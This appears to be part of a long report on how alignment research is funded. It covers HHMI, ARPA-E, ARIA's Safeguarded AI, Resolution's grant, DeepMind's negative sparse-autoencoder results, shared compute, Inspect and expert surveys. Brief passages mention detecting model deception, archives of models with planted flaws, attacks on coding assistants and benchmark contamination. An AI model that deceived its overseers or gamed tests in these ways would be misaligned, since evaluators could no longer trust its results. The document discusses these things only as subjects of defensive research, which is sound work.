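Much of the case for leaving scientists alone for longer comes from one comparison in American medical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) studied scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large nonprofit. HHMI usually appoints people for five years and lets them change projects at any time. If it drops someone, it keeps paying for two more years while they look for other money. A standard NIH grant lasts three to five years and pays for a project the applicant has planned in detail. A scientist whose project fails will struggle to renew the grant.

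The economists followed 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995. HHMI picks people who are already doing very well, so the economists compared them with scientists in similar fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, giving more weight to those whose records most resembled those of HHMI's scientists. By their preferred estimate, HHMI's support increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39 per cent, and the number among the most cited 1 per cent by 97 per cent. HHMI's scientists also failed more often, publishing 35 per cent more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work.

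The two groups did about equally well for the first three years, and HHMI's scientists pulled ahead only after four or five. HHMI's reviews allowed for this delay. Scientists' performance made no clear difference to whether HHMI renewed their funding the first time, but a large difference the second time. HHMI dropped about 15 per cent of them at the first review and 28 per cent of the rest at the second.

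HHMI did not choose scientists at random, and its judges may have been good at spotting people who were about to do their best work. It also gave them generous budgets, and they published no more papers per dollar than scientists with NIH grants. The blog Nintil calls the effect "perhaps too good to be true" and doubts that the approach would work beyond a small elite. Alignment funders also have few researchers with long records to judge, because the field is so young.

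### How ARPA-E changed and ended projects

ARPA-E supervises its projects far more closely. Its directors meet each team at least every quarter and rate the project green, yellow or red. A green project is on track, a yellow one has missed milestones but can recover, and a red one has missed a major milestone and may not recover. *ARPA-E's Internal Operations*, from the National Academies, reports how often ratings changed from one quarter to the next, using data analysed by Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney.

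| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

If each rating depended only on the one before, a red project would have a 28 per cent chance of being green a year later and a 26 per cent chance of being red. These estimates are somewhat optimistic, because projects that ARPA-E ended dropped out of the data. ARPA-E had no fixed rule for ending projects at their first red rating, and some survived several red quarters in a row. Such a rule would have ended many projects that recovered.

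ARPA-E ended only 25 projects early, probably about one in nine of those completed. The National Academies give the number completed as 440 in one place and 234 in another, but 234 looks right because ARPA-E had started only 471 projects by the end of 2015 and many were still running. Directors changed projects much more often than they ended them. At least 45 per cent of projects gained or lost a milestone, and the average project received an extra $200,000 and six months.

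A later study, *Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020), found that ARPA-E's directors changed projects more in response to bad performance than to good. Projects whose time or money ARPA-E cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. Either the directors had correctly identified the weaker projects, or the cuts themselves did some damage. Goldstein and Kearney concluded that close management helps an agency that takes big risks at the start. ARPA-E took such risks, since about half its projects would not have been funded if it had followed reviewers' scores.

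An alignment funder could easily copy the quarterly meetings, but the ratings would mean less. An engineer can measure whether a battery has reached its target cost, but papers and new hires are weak evidence that an alignment method will work.

### ARIA cancels its largest award

ARIA, Britain's version of DARPA, has stopped part of a large bet related to alignment. Its £59m Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 under David Dalrymple, who wanted to build a "gatekeeper" for powerful AI. Experts would write a mathematical model of, say, a power grid and specify the limits the grid had to stay within. An AI system would propose a way to run the grid, along with a proof that the grid would stay within those limits. The gatekeeper would check the proof and reject the proposal if the proof failed.

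ARIA's programme had separate parts for mathematical tools, machine learning and practical applications. *Safeguarded AI* (2025), its call for proposals, offered £18m for the machine learning part, nearly a third of the programme's budget, to a single nonprofit. ARIA set aside another £1m for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing detailed plans, and warned that it might choose none of them. It also planned to ask applicants to predict their results while allowing for general improvements in AI.

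Those improvements came faster than ARIA expected, and it cancelled the award before choosing a winner. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an ARIA interview published in November 2025, Dalrymple said that the last four or five frontier models had all exceeded his expectations. Tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, supported this. He now expected ordinary models to gain many of the necessary abilities "by default", so a team dedicated to developing them would add much less. He had already thought the competition would probably end without a winner, but it had not occurred to him that he could stop it so close to the deadline until ARIA's chief technology officer suggested it.

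ARIA moved the £18m into the programme's mathematical tools. It later also dropped the second phase of the applications work, which would have tested the approach on physical systems such as power grids, and shifted its attention to cybersecurity. According to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*, rapid progress had disproved an early assumption that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

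The programme also gave up Dalrymple's hope that successful demonstrations would help build international agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind a gatekeeper. Nora Ammann, who has since replaced him as director, wrote in the programme's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely agreement had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with software that AI agents write and prove secure.

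ARIA was probably right to cancel the award, and it did so at a good moment. It had not yet chosen a winner or set up a new organisation, and it had risked at most £1m on preparation. The evidence was also unusually easy to interpret because it concerned what other people's models could do, and no researcher had to admit that an idea had failed.

ARIA has not yet faced the harder decision of whether to end its central bet on formal verification. It kept the £18m inside the programme and spent it on a larger version of the same bet. If frontier models can replace a specialist machine learning team, they may soon build many of the mathematical tools too. ARIA could reply that shared tools are a public good that no lab has enough reason to pay for. ARIA did not say in the call how much AI progress would make it withdraw the award, so outsiders can't tell whether it did so promptly or months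 late.

In the new thesis, Ammann is more open about what could go wrong and lists questions that the programme will keep revisiting, including whether people will still be able to steer frontier models reasonably well through 2030. The programme is due to finish at the end of 2027, but its latest call, described on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, includes quicker tests. Teams will build secure software in eight-week cycles. A separate team will attack each system they produce, and a few successful attacks could reveal more about the approach than a year of progress reports.

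### Resolution and its $160m

Coefficient Giving has placed a much larger bet on a single organisation, Resolution. The nonprofit launched in June 2026 under the name Sequent (Clark 2026, *Import AI 461*). Its founders came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team and from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies the mathematics of how neural networks learn. Geoffrey Irving, formerly the institute's chief scientist, directs the research. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years.

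The grant is worth $160m, more than four times what Coefficient Giving gave Redwood Research. Resolution will receive $108m as a base and up to $52m more depending on its hiring and compute needs. A small part of the base is for grants to other researchers and shared infrastructure for the field. The funder confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation and is Resolution's only funder for now.

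Resolution argues that labs' current methods mostly react to problems as they appear. Those methods may work, but they give little reason for confidence before a lab trains a system far more capable than people. In an interview with Reed (2026), Irving said he expected a "phase shift" as models move beyond human intelligence. If he is right, good behaviour in today's models is weak evidence of how later ones will behave. Resolution wants theory that explains when alignment seen in training will carry over to situations that nobody can control. For example, it hopes to prove that, under certain assumptions, a training method such as debate makes unsafe behaviour very unlikely if training runs long enough.

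The thesis also depends on AI systems doing much of the research. Resolution expects theory to make this safer, because people can use both proofs and experiments to catch false progress, and it says "a proof is worth a thousand experiments". It also thinks researchers from different areas will help each other more if they work in one organisation. If separate organisations exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence is a few years away, they will have very few chances to combine their work.

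Resolution is therefore one large bet on an organisation and its leaders, but it includes a portfolio of research directions. Several research directors will have considerable freedom to choose their own work. *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* reports that one group already expects to disagree with others about priorities and that Resolution plans to publish some of the discussion. Having several directions protects against one mistaken theory, but it doesn't help if the leaders hire badly or if theory in general has little to offer.

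Resolution says openly that it does not think any of its approaches is highly likely to succeed by itself, and that it is not confident AI will speed up the research in time. It notes that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how labs build their largest models. It may also draw experienced researchers away from other organisations. The table turns Resolution's main assumptions into questions that a funder could check. The tests are illustrations, not terms of the grant.

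| What Resolution assumes | What would count against it after two or three years |
|---|---|
| Theory can improve alignment in real neural networks | No lab has changed how it trains or tests a model because of the research |
| AI can speed up theoretical work without filling it with mistakes | Outside experts find serious errors in a random sample of results, or checking takes as long as doing the work by hand |
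| Different research areas gain from being in one organisation | Hardly any results combine two areas |
| Good security will bring access to the best models | Labs still refuse access, or give it equally to smaller groups |

Failure is harder to define than this table suggests, because Resolution promises either progress or evidence of why alignment is hard. Seeking such evidence is sensible, since a convincing obstacle could persuade governments to slow AI development. But three years without progress could look like evidence that the problem is hard when the real reason was a poor choice of method. A funder could guard against this by agreeing in advance on what counts as a useful negative result, such as a proof that a whole class of training methods cannot give the guarantee people want.

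The conditions that Resolution has announced for the extra $52m concern hiring and compute. They protect Coefficient Giving from paying for staff and computers that Resolution doesn't need, but Resolution could meet them without making progress in its research. This can reasonably be defended, because early results in theory are a poor guide to later ones, and HHMI's example suggests that strict early targets would push researchers towards safe projects. HHMI also decides on renewals in about six weeks, but it has five years of the scientist's work to look at, whereas Coefficient Giving had the founders' earlier records and a new organisation's plans.

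Coefficient Giving could decide quickly because it was the only funder, but that will also make it harder to stop. Resolution might have to close if Coefficient Giving withdrew, so Coefficient Giving could feel obliged to continue even if it had lost confidence. A second funder would reduce that pressure and could bring a separate opinion. Resolution hopes to find other funders once it has results. Coefficient Giving may soon have more cases like this, since its *Project Tailwind* is looking for founders to start other ambitious AI safety initiatives.

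### Letting losers go

Rodrik thought stopping losers matters more than picking winners, and in *Industrial Policy for the Twenty-First Century* (2004) he recommended that subsidies come with clear measures of success and failure and an end date. He accepted that even good policies would sometimes back the wrong projects, and wanted governments to keep the cost of those mistakes low. By this standard, a funder is probably too cautious if all its bets succeed.

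Ending a bad bet is hard even with market prices as a guide, as American officials found with Solyndra. Alignment funders have no such prices, and they have to wait years for results that may still be ambiguous. They also depend on advice from people with a stake in the answer. Most people who know enough to judge a specialised theory are working on it, and many of the others chose a rival approach and may dismiss it too readily. The staff who recommended the grant also have their own reputations at stake.

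Having rival researchers agree on tests before a mission would help here too, because critics would find it harder to dismiss a success and supporters would find it harder to explain away a failure. If the two sides can't agree on any test, the funder should make a smaller bet.

### How Google DeepMind scaled back sparse autoencoders

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability researchers gave a good example of stopping work in response to evidence. They had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into thousands of simpler features. Researchers hoped each feature would match something a person could understand, such as a place, an emotion or an intention to deceive. In 2024 the team had released more than 400 of these autoencoders.

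The team then tried the sparse autoencoders on a practical task, recognising when a user's request had a harmful purpose. *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*, by Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, compares detectors that used the autoencoders' features with a linear probe, a much simpler method that looks for a pattern directly in the model's internal activity. The important test used kinds of requests that had not appeared in training, including attempts to get round the model's safeguards.

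The linear probe was almost perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. Detectors that used only a few features learned the training examples but did clearly worse on new ones. Training new autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority and work on other kinds of interpretability.

The test was convincing because it compared the researchers' detectors with the simple method. The detectors' accuracy alone might have looked respectable, and a count of labelled features would have been even more misleading.

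One disappointing task did not prove the whole approach useless. A linear probe needs examples of its target, but sparse autoencoders might help researchers notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for. The team also found them useful for spotting flaws in its data. Work on the approach continued even though the team had reduced its bet. In the same month, Anthropic published research that used a related method to trace how its models reach their answers, and in December Google DeepMind released a new set of autoencoders for its Gemma 3 models.

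The researchers could also change direction without losing their jobs. Staff at a nonprofit built around sparse autoencoders would have had to publish the same results knowing that doing so might close the organisation. A funder that wants this kind of honesty from a nonprofit should promise it enough money for the staff to move to other work if they find their method fails.

### Writing down how the grant could end

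A funder can settle most of what stopping a grant requires before the grant starts, when nobody has yet failed. It should write down what has to be true for the research to succeed, when it will check each assumption, and what result would make it end or shrink the grant. The table lists these for an imaginary four-year, £20m grant to develop a way of detecting deception from a model's internal activity.

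| When | Question | If the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Every six months | Would labs or ordinary AI models produce this method soon anyway? | Move the remaining money to work they would not do |
| After one year | Does the team have the staff and model access it needs? | Pay only for a small core team until it does |
| After two years | Does the method find more planted flaws than the simplest alternative? | Repeat the test with flaws from a different team, and end work on the method if it fails again |
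| After three years | Does it still work on a much larger model? | Spend the last year closing the project and publishing what went wrong |

Asking the first question would have revealed the change that led ARIA to cancel its £18m award. The third question follows Google DeepMind's example of comparing a method with a simple alternative. Outsiders should run the tests and be paid the same whatever the result.

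The funder should also decide in advance who can overrule the plan. ARPA-E's directors were right to keep some discretion. A team can miss a target because its leader was ill or because the target turned out to be a bad one. But a funder that changes a test should record the date and the reason. Otherwise it could lower the standard a little at every review and not notice that it had stopped applying one.

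The original budget should include money for closing down, because people will be more honest about failure if it doesn't leave them without pay the next month. If the funder kept back £2m of the £20m, the staff would have several months to finish papers, share their data and find other work. HHMI's two years of extra support is more generous than most alignment funders could manage, but a shorter period follows the same principle.

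### The risk of stopping too soon

Strict stopping rules can also end research that would have succeeded. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the NIH to support three projects, and its reviewers advised him to drop the one on altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. Azoulay and colleagues say he put almost all his effort into that project anyway. He had strong evidence within four years and later shared a Nobel Prize for it. By his own account, he would have lost his funding if the evidence had come too late. Stories like this are memorable because they end well, and many other scientists must have ignored their reviewers and found nothing.

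The size of the risk depends on how good the test is. Suppose a funder has 100 bets, 20 of them sound, and tests them each year. Sound bets pass 70 per cent of the time and unsound ones 30 per cent.

| Stopping rule | Sound bets ended (out of 20) | Unsound bets ended (out of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| One failed test | 6 | 56 |
| Two failed tests in a row | About 2 | About 39 |

Waiting for a second failure saves about four sound bets, but the funder has to pay for another year of all 62 bets that failed the first test. At £5m each, that would cost £310m, or about £74m per sound bet saved. About 17 more unsound bets would also continue. This might be worth the money if one success could prevent a catastrophe, but few alignment funders have that much, and money spent on second chances can't fund new ideas. The calculation also assumes that errors in the two tests are independent. If the test is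 biased against a research direction in the same way each year, repeating it will achieve little.

A better test would help more than giving bets a second year. If sound bets passed the test 90 per cent of the time and unsound ones 10 per cent, ending bets after one failure would lose 2 of the 20 sound ones and remove 72 of the 80 unsound ones. A funder worried about ending bets that are slow to succeed should therefore spend more on its tests before relaxing its rules.

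The funder can also shrink a failed bet without ending it. Spending £500,000 a year on each of the 62, enough to keep a few researchers, would cost £31m instead of £310m, and the funder could expand a team again if its prospects improved. Canada kept neural network research going in roughly this way. The method works better for theory than for directions that need large experiments, because a team that can't afford to train a model can't produce the result that would restore its funding.

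## Paying for compute, tools and data that every direction can use

A funder that can't tell which research directions will work can pay for infrastructure that several of them need. If one direction fails, researchers in the others can still use the infrastructure.

Suppose three research directions look equally promising, but only one will turn out to matter. A grant that raises one direction's chance of success by 6 percentage points has a one in three chance of going to the right direction, so it is worth 2 points on average. A shared tool that costs the same and raises every direction's chance by 3 points is worth 3 points. The tool is the better choice whenever it helps each direction more than a third as much as a dedicated grant would. This threshold is low, but a tool that only one direction can use doesn't meet it.

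### Why no single user pays

If 30 research groups would each save £20,000 a year by using software that costs £200,000 a year to maintain, together they would save £600,000. But no group would spend £200,000 to save £20,000, and each would rather wait for another to pay. A frontier lab could easily afford it, but has little reason to make the software work with its competitors' models.

Even when someone pays for a shared collection, researchers may not contribute to it. Furman and Stern (2007), in *A Penny for your Quotes*, describe this problem in biology, where researchers often need another laboratory's cells or microbes to build on its findings. A scientist who keeps control of the material can ask for co-authorship of any work that uses it, and outsiders are less likely to find mistakes in the original work. A funder may therefore have to require deposits as well as pay for storage.

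Storage also has to outlast any one grant, because nobody knows what will turn out to be useful. In 1967 Thomas Brock discovered a heat-loving bacterium in the hot springs of Yellowstone National Park. In 1983 Kary Mullis conceived a method of copying DNA, and biologists came to rely on an enzyme from Brock's bacterium to use it.

### What happened when biologists shared materials and data

Furman and Stern later measured how sharing research materials affected citations. They followed 108 articles whose materials suddenly moved from less accessible collections to the American Type Culture Collection, the world's largest biological resource centre. They compared these with 108 similar articles whose materials did not become easier to get. Citations to the first group rose by 57 to 135 per cent after the move, according to MIT News' *How research goes viral*. Articles in lesser-known journals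 gained more than those in leading ones.

The economists needed this design because the centre tended to hold materials from important work. In their early results, articles with materials at the centre already had about twice as many citations as similar articles before the deposit had any effect. A simple comparison would have included that difference in the estimate of the deposit's effect.

Furman and Stern also compared the cost of a deposit with the cost of new research. A deposit cost about $10,000 and led to 8 to 37 extra citations over five years, or roughly $270 to $1,240 per citation. University biology departments spent $2,400 to $4,200 on research per citation. Furman and Stern concluded that making existing work accessible gave 3 to 10 times the return of funding another experiment. With the lower research cost, their figures give about 2 to 9 times, which is still a good return.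 But citations measure how much attention research gets, so a popular but mistaken method would also do well.

Even a short restriction on access can do lasting damage. In 2001 the company Celera published a draft of the human genome but charged for some uses of its data. Academics could use the data freely for non-commercial research, while companies had to negotiate a licence for any product. The public Human Genome Project was widely expected to sequence the same genes by 2003 and make the data free.

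Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, compared the 1,682 genes that Celera had controlled with other genes sequenced in the same year. By 2009, Celera's genes had an average of 1.2 publications each, against 2.1 for the others, and 3 per cent of them had a diagnostic test, against 5.4 per cent. Part of this gap arose because public scientists had gone first to genes with known medical value. Williams therefore also compared Celera genes that became free in 2002 with those that became free in 2003, a difference in timing that seemed unrelated to the genes' value. Scientists soon published about both groups at a similar rate, but knowledge of the second group stayed about a year behind.

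She estimates that Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30 per cent overall. She did not conclude that Celera did more harm than good, because competition from the company may have sped up the public project. Her results suggest that a government could have done better by paying Celera a lump sum to release the data. An alignment funder could make similar offers for datasets or tools that a company already has and doesn't need to keep secret.

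The Protein Data Bank shows how valuable shared data can become for AI. It opened in 1971 with seven experimentally determined protein structures, and journals and funders later required researchers to deposit new ones. By 2020 Google DeepMind could train AlphaFold 2, which predicts a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, on about 170,000 structures. At a common estimate of $100,000 each, the experiments had cost around $17bn, more than any company would have paid to train one model.

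AlphaFold's developers also had a good test. Every two years since 1994, teams in a contest called CASP have predicted protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. Alignment researchers have no equivalent of the data or the test, because nobody has thousands of models known to be aligned or misaligned. The nearest substitute would be an archive of models with planted flaws and a record of each flaw, some of it kept secret. It would have the limits of any test with planted flaws, but it would be useful much sooner than the Protein Data Bank was.

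### Why shared resources favour some directions

Compute and tools don't help everyone equally, even though they are open to everyone in principle. The best evidence comes from the first computers at American universities. *Technological Breakthroughs and the Progress of Science* (Aldighieri and Malpassi, 2026) traces 2,200 installations at 184 universities, mostly in the 1950s and 1960s. About half the machines were in shared centres, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) paid for computers on condition that the whole university could use them.

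The economists compared fields that relied on heavy calculation in the early 1940s with other fields at the same university, before and after the first computer arrived. In the physical sciences, publications in the calculation-heavy fields rose by 15 per cent relative to the others, and citations by 22 per cent. In the social sciences, publications rose by 10 per cent and citations by 32 per cent on the same measure. Simulations became a larger share of research and studies based on observation a smaller share, although both increased in number.

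Computers did not harm fields that had relied very little on calculation. In a separate comparison, publications in those fields rose by 17 per cent, compared with 31 per cent in fields that had relied heavily on calculation. These results are early, and they assume that universities did not buy computers just when the calculation-heavy fields were about to grow anyway.

Free compute probably affects alignment research similarly, helping experimenters more than theorists. Tools also affect which questions people ask. If the best free software measures how models behave, students will tend to choose projects about behaviour, even when it matters more why a model behaved that way.

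A funder can reduce this bias by letting applicants choose between compute and its cost in cash. Theorists could then use the money to hire a colleague, and the funder would learn from applicants' choices how much they value the compute.

### Public compute in Britain and the United States

Governments pay for the most expensive shared resources, but mostly for other kinds of research. Britain's main public computer for AI, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened fully in July 2025. It cost £225m, more than eight times what the Alignment Project has awarded in grants. The government plans to increase public AI computing capacity twentyfold by 2030. No published breakdown shows how much of this capacity alignment researchers use.

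The American equivalent is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the NSF runs with 13 federal agencies and 28 private contributors. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, but Government Executive (2026) reports that the NSF is making it permanent. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the NSF is paying $35m over five years for a centre to coordinate it. That money covers a website, training and support staff, while the computers come from other budgets and from companies. About 900 research teams and educators used the pilot in its first two and a half years.

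Few of the researchers using the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) were working on alignment, judging by the five projects in the National Science Foundation's *NAIRR at 2 years*. One project identifies farm pests, another plans treatment for cervical cancer, and a third tests whether AI can untie knots. A fourth studies hidden attacks on AI coding assistants, and the fifth helps researchers look inside large models. An alignment funder might achieve more by helping researchers apply for NAIRR compute than by buying its own. OpenMined, a nonprofit that takes part in NAIRR, found in *Two Years In* that "simply listing resources on a portal is not enough" and that researchers also needed training and close collaboration.

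### Getting access to the models themselves

Public computers don't host the labs' best models, but researchers can pay to query them, and some funders cover the bill. The UK AI Security Institute's *Alignment Project* offers credits for both model queries and cloud computing. Its backers include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Credits cost a company less than their face value in cash because the company is giving away its own product.

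Credits let researchers see a model's answers but not the computations behind them. This is enough for many evaluations and for work on debate, but not for interpretability. Kraprayoon proposed a trade in which companies would give government-funded researchers access to models and compute. In return, the companies would see security improvements early and keep full commercial rights to the results, while the government could use the results for its own purposes. These terms would probably make companies more willing to join, but they would have the most reason to join projects that improve their products.

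The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs large models whose weights are public and lets researchers inspect or change every step of the computation from their own laptops. Northeastern University built it with a $9m award from the NSF, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*, and it runs on public supercomputers in Illinois. It is free to researchers who have an American affiliation or collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*.

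Researchers can save a lot of money by sharing large models. Llama 3.1 405B, one of NDIF's models, has 405 billion parameters, which take up about 810 gigabytes at the usual two bytes each. An Nvidia H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a research group would need at least six of these expensive chips just to load the model. An experiment may then use them for less than a second. On NDIF, many researchers can take turns using one copy.

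NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists more than 100 universities and laboratories and over 1,000 research citations, but not how many users work on alignment. A European version is much smaller. Its pilot at Ansbach University in Germany had 16 users, who tested it on models including GPT-2 and DeepSeek-R1-70B (*eDIF* (2025)).

These services solve only part of the access problem. *NDIF*, a conference poster by NDIF's team, surveyed 184 recent interpretability studies and found a 40 per cent gap on a broad knowledge test between the models researchers usually study and frontier systems. NDIF can narrow that gap, but Llama 3.1 405B dates from July 2024. If the most worrying behaviour appears only in the newest private models, researchers will need agreements with the labs to study it.

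### Inspect and shared benchmarks

Software is the cheapest kind of infrastructure to share, because each additional user costs almost nothing. The UK AI Security Institute wrote Inspect to run its own evaluations of models, then released it for free. Researchers can use it to give different models the same tasks, record what happens and repeat the test later. The institute says more than 240 people have contributed to Inspect's main code, and it has since published a guide to the other systems an evaluation team needs. It does not report Inspect's cost separately.

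Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had already run tens of thousands of tests with its own evaluation software. It replaced that software with Inspect after a three-month trial, partly to avoid "duplication of effort" (Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect*). Apollo's decision to switch is better evidence of Inspect's value than the number of contributors, since switching took effort.

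Benchmarks, the standard sets of tasks that testers run with such software, are harder to maintain. A research team usually publishes a benchmark with a paper and then moves on, and the code soon stops working. Inspect Evals's volunteers and staff collect these benchmarks, repair them and respond to users' complaints. Their users include METR and the British and American governments' testing bodies, yet the maintainers have sought donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. Researchers get little credit for repairs, so this work is a good thing for a small funder to pay for.

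A widely used benchmark can also mislead many people at once. Once its questions are on the internet, a model may be trained on them and score well without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Biologists made a comparable mistake for decades by using dozens of supposedly different cell lines that contained cells from one woman, Henrietta Lacks. Resource centres helped by checking the identity of their samples. An alignment funder should pay for similar checks on benchmarks, and for new secret questions like those CASP uses in every round.

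### A survey that ranked a shared library first

One survey appears to give strong support to shared resources. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked experts to compare 68 possible projects, though in AI security rather than alignment. The security company Irregular and the research institute RAND ran it. Fourteen people rated importance at a workshop, seven others rated the effort each project would take, and researchers counted how many organisations were already working on it. The score was

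cost-effectiveness = importance ÷ (effort × (existing projects + 1))

An online library of guidance and training materials came first.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| Library of AI security resources | 8.75 | 2.29 |
| Methods for auditing AI companies and systems | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Specifications for expert attack tests | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| National strategy to deter theft or sabotage of AI | 46.89 | 0.18 |
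| Hardware that protects models while they run | 42.73 | 0.02 |

The library did well because it would be easy to build and few people were working on it, even though the experts thought it much less important than the other projects.

The result also depends on one expert's rating. Experts rated importance from 1 to 5, and Gekker and colleagues converted these ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a single top rating can dominate an average. The average and spread they published for the library are possible only if twelve people rated it and one of them gave it a 5. Without that rating, its average importance would have been below 0.5 and it would have dropped out of the top ten.

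Irregular sells audits and attack tests, the subjects of the second and third projects in the table, and its staff helped design the survey. RAND told its independent reviewers about this conflict of interest and asked them to look for signs of bias. The library raises less concern about bias. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) concludes that the most cost-effective projects are "foundational", while the most important ones tend to need governments or large institutions. The survey therefore supports spending a little on cheap shared materials, but it provides almost no evidence on whether to buy a supercomputer.

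### When AI does more of the research

AI systems that can write code, run experiments and prove theorems change what researchers run short of. Suppose a project needs six weeks of programming, three weeks of waiting for experiments and one week of checking the results. If AI makes the programming ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks instead of 10, and the share of time spent waiting for experiments rises from 30% to about 65%. Making the programming a hundred times faster would save only about another half a week. More compute would then help more than another programmer, at least if it sped up the experiments.

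Checking results could become a bigger obstacle than compute. If AI systems produce 20 plausible results a week and a researcher can check two, better AI will mostly add to the backlog of unchecked results. Tools that check results automatically would then become more valuable, including tests with known answers, such as finding planted flaws, and software that verifies proofs. This is an argument for ARIA's decision to move £18m into mathematical tools, and for the compute money in Resolution's grant.

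Automation may also make funding for compute favour experiments less. A theorist who uses AI to search for proofs needs computing power too, and might spend more on it than on an assistant's salary. However, theorists would still gain less where nobody can reliably check an argument.

Funding tools is risky because the next AI model may make them unnecessary. A programming team could spend two years on software that an AI system later writes in a day. Funders should be most careful with software that mainly saves researchers time, because ordinary AI progress is likely to do the same. A better model can't replace secret test questions or permission to study a lab's systems, and it can't recover experimental records that nobody kept. It could help maintain software like Inspect, but users would still need someone to set common standards and vouch for the results.

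Computers go out of date as well, so a funder with uncertain plans should usually rent them. Renting costs more per hour of steady use, but the funder can stop or switch to newer chips. Either way, the funder needs rules on what people may use the compute for, since the same chips can make AI more powerful.

### Dividing £30m between researchers and compute

Suppose a funder has £30m, and each project needs £200,000 for a researcher's time and £100,000 for compute. If neither is already paid for, the funder could fund 100 projects, spending £20m on researchers and £10m on compute.

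But the field already has some of what it needs. It might have 60 researchers with salaries but no compute, or spare compute for 60 projects but no researchers to use it. The table shows how many projects the field could complete in each case.

| Researchers | Compute | If compute is scarce | If researchers are scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| £24m | £6m | 60 projects | 120 projects |
| £20m | £10m | 100 projects | 100 projects |
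| £16m | £14m | 140 projects | 80 projects |

The first split is best if researchers are scarce, and the last is best if compute is scarce. The last split does better on average if the funder puts the chance that compute is scarce above one in three. This is because a project's compute costs half as much as its researcher, so it is cheaper to buy compute for researchers who lack it than to hire researchers to use idle computers. The middle split is never the best, but it guarantees 100 projects.

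Now suppose AI takes over half of each researcher's work, so a project needs £100,000 for people and £200,000 for compute. If compute is scarce, the 60 researchers could now handle 120 projects, and the funder should spend £28m on compute and £2m on people. If researchers are scarce, it should spend £18m on compute and £12m on people. In both cases the best split moves a long way towards compute, although the total cost of a project hasn't changed.

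These numbers rest on the assumptions that all researchers are equally good, all projects are equally useful, and extra people can't make up for missing compute. In practice, researchers can often choose smaller experiments. A funder that took the £2m figure literally might lose the few people able to tell whether the AI's work was any good.

The funder can choose the split in two stages. With the original costs, it could spend £10m on researchers and £5m on compute, then ask grantees what they were waiting for. If they lacked compute, it could spend £6m of the remaining £15m on researchers and £9m on compute, and still reach 140 projects. If the computers were idle, it could spend £14m on researchers and £1m on compute, and reach 120. This would take longer, but the funder would no longer have to guess whether researchers or compute were scarce.

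## Choosing among applicants and staying independent of the AI companies

To choose well among applicants, a funder needs advice from people who understand alignment research. Many of these people are applying for the same money, have worked with an applicant, or work for an AI company.

### How the Alignment Project chose 60 projects

The Alignment Project is a useful example because its organisers have published a good deal about how they chose projects. Applications opened on 30 July 2025 and closed six weeks later. The figures in the table come from the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

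| Stage | What happened | Proposals left |
|---|---|---|
| Short application | Researchers at 466 institutions in 42 countries applied | More than 800 |
| First review | Staff checked eligibility and scored each application on five criteria | 101 |
| Full proposal | Each applicant worked with a member of staff on the plan and budget | 101 |
| Final review | Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals in depth | 60 |

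At most 7.5 per cent of applicants succeeded. They received between £50,000 and £1m each, or about £450,000 on average.

Under the five criteria in the AI Security Institute's *How to apply*, reviewers asked whether a project was relevant to the fund's aims, feasible, original and likely to be of practical use, and whether the team could deliver it. No criterion covered capability spillovers or whether the research would happen without the grant. The institute's smaller Challenge Fund does ask applicants whether their research would happen without its funding.

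The first review removed about 87 per cent of applicants, while 59 per cent of shortlisted applicants won a grant. Yet the timetable allowed only a week for the first review. If ten people had shared the work, each would have had to judge 16 applications a day. That is enough time to reject a proposal unrelated to alignment, but the fund had invited unusual ideas from unfamiliar fields, which take longer to understand.

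The short first stage did save applicants a lot of work. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which lead researchers spent an average of 116 hours on each proposal to the US National Science Foundation. At that rate, full proposals from 800 teams would have taken about 50 years of working time, compared with between six and seven years for 101 teams.

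Staff spent four weeks helping shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, but a separate panel made the final assessment. This was sensible because someone who has spent a month on a proposal knows it well and probably wants it to win.

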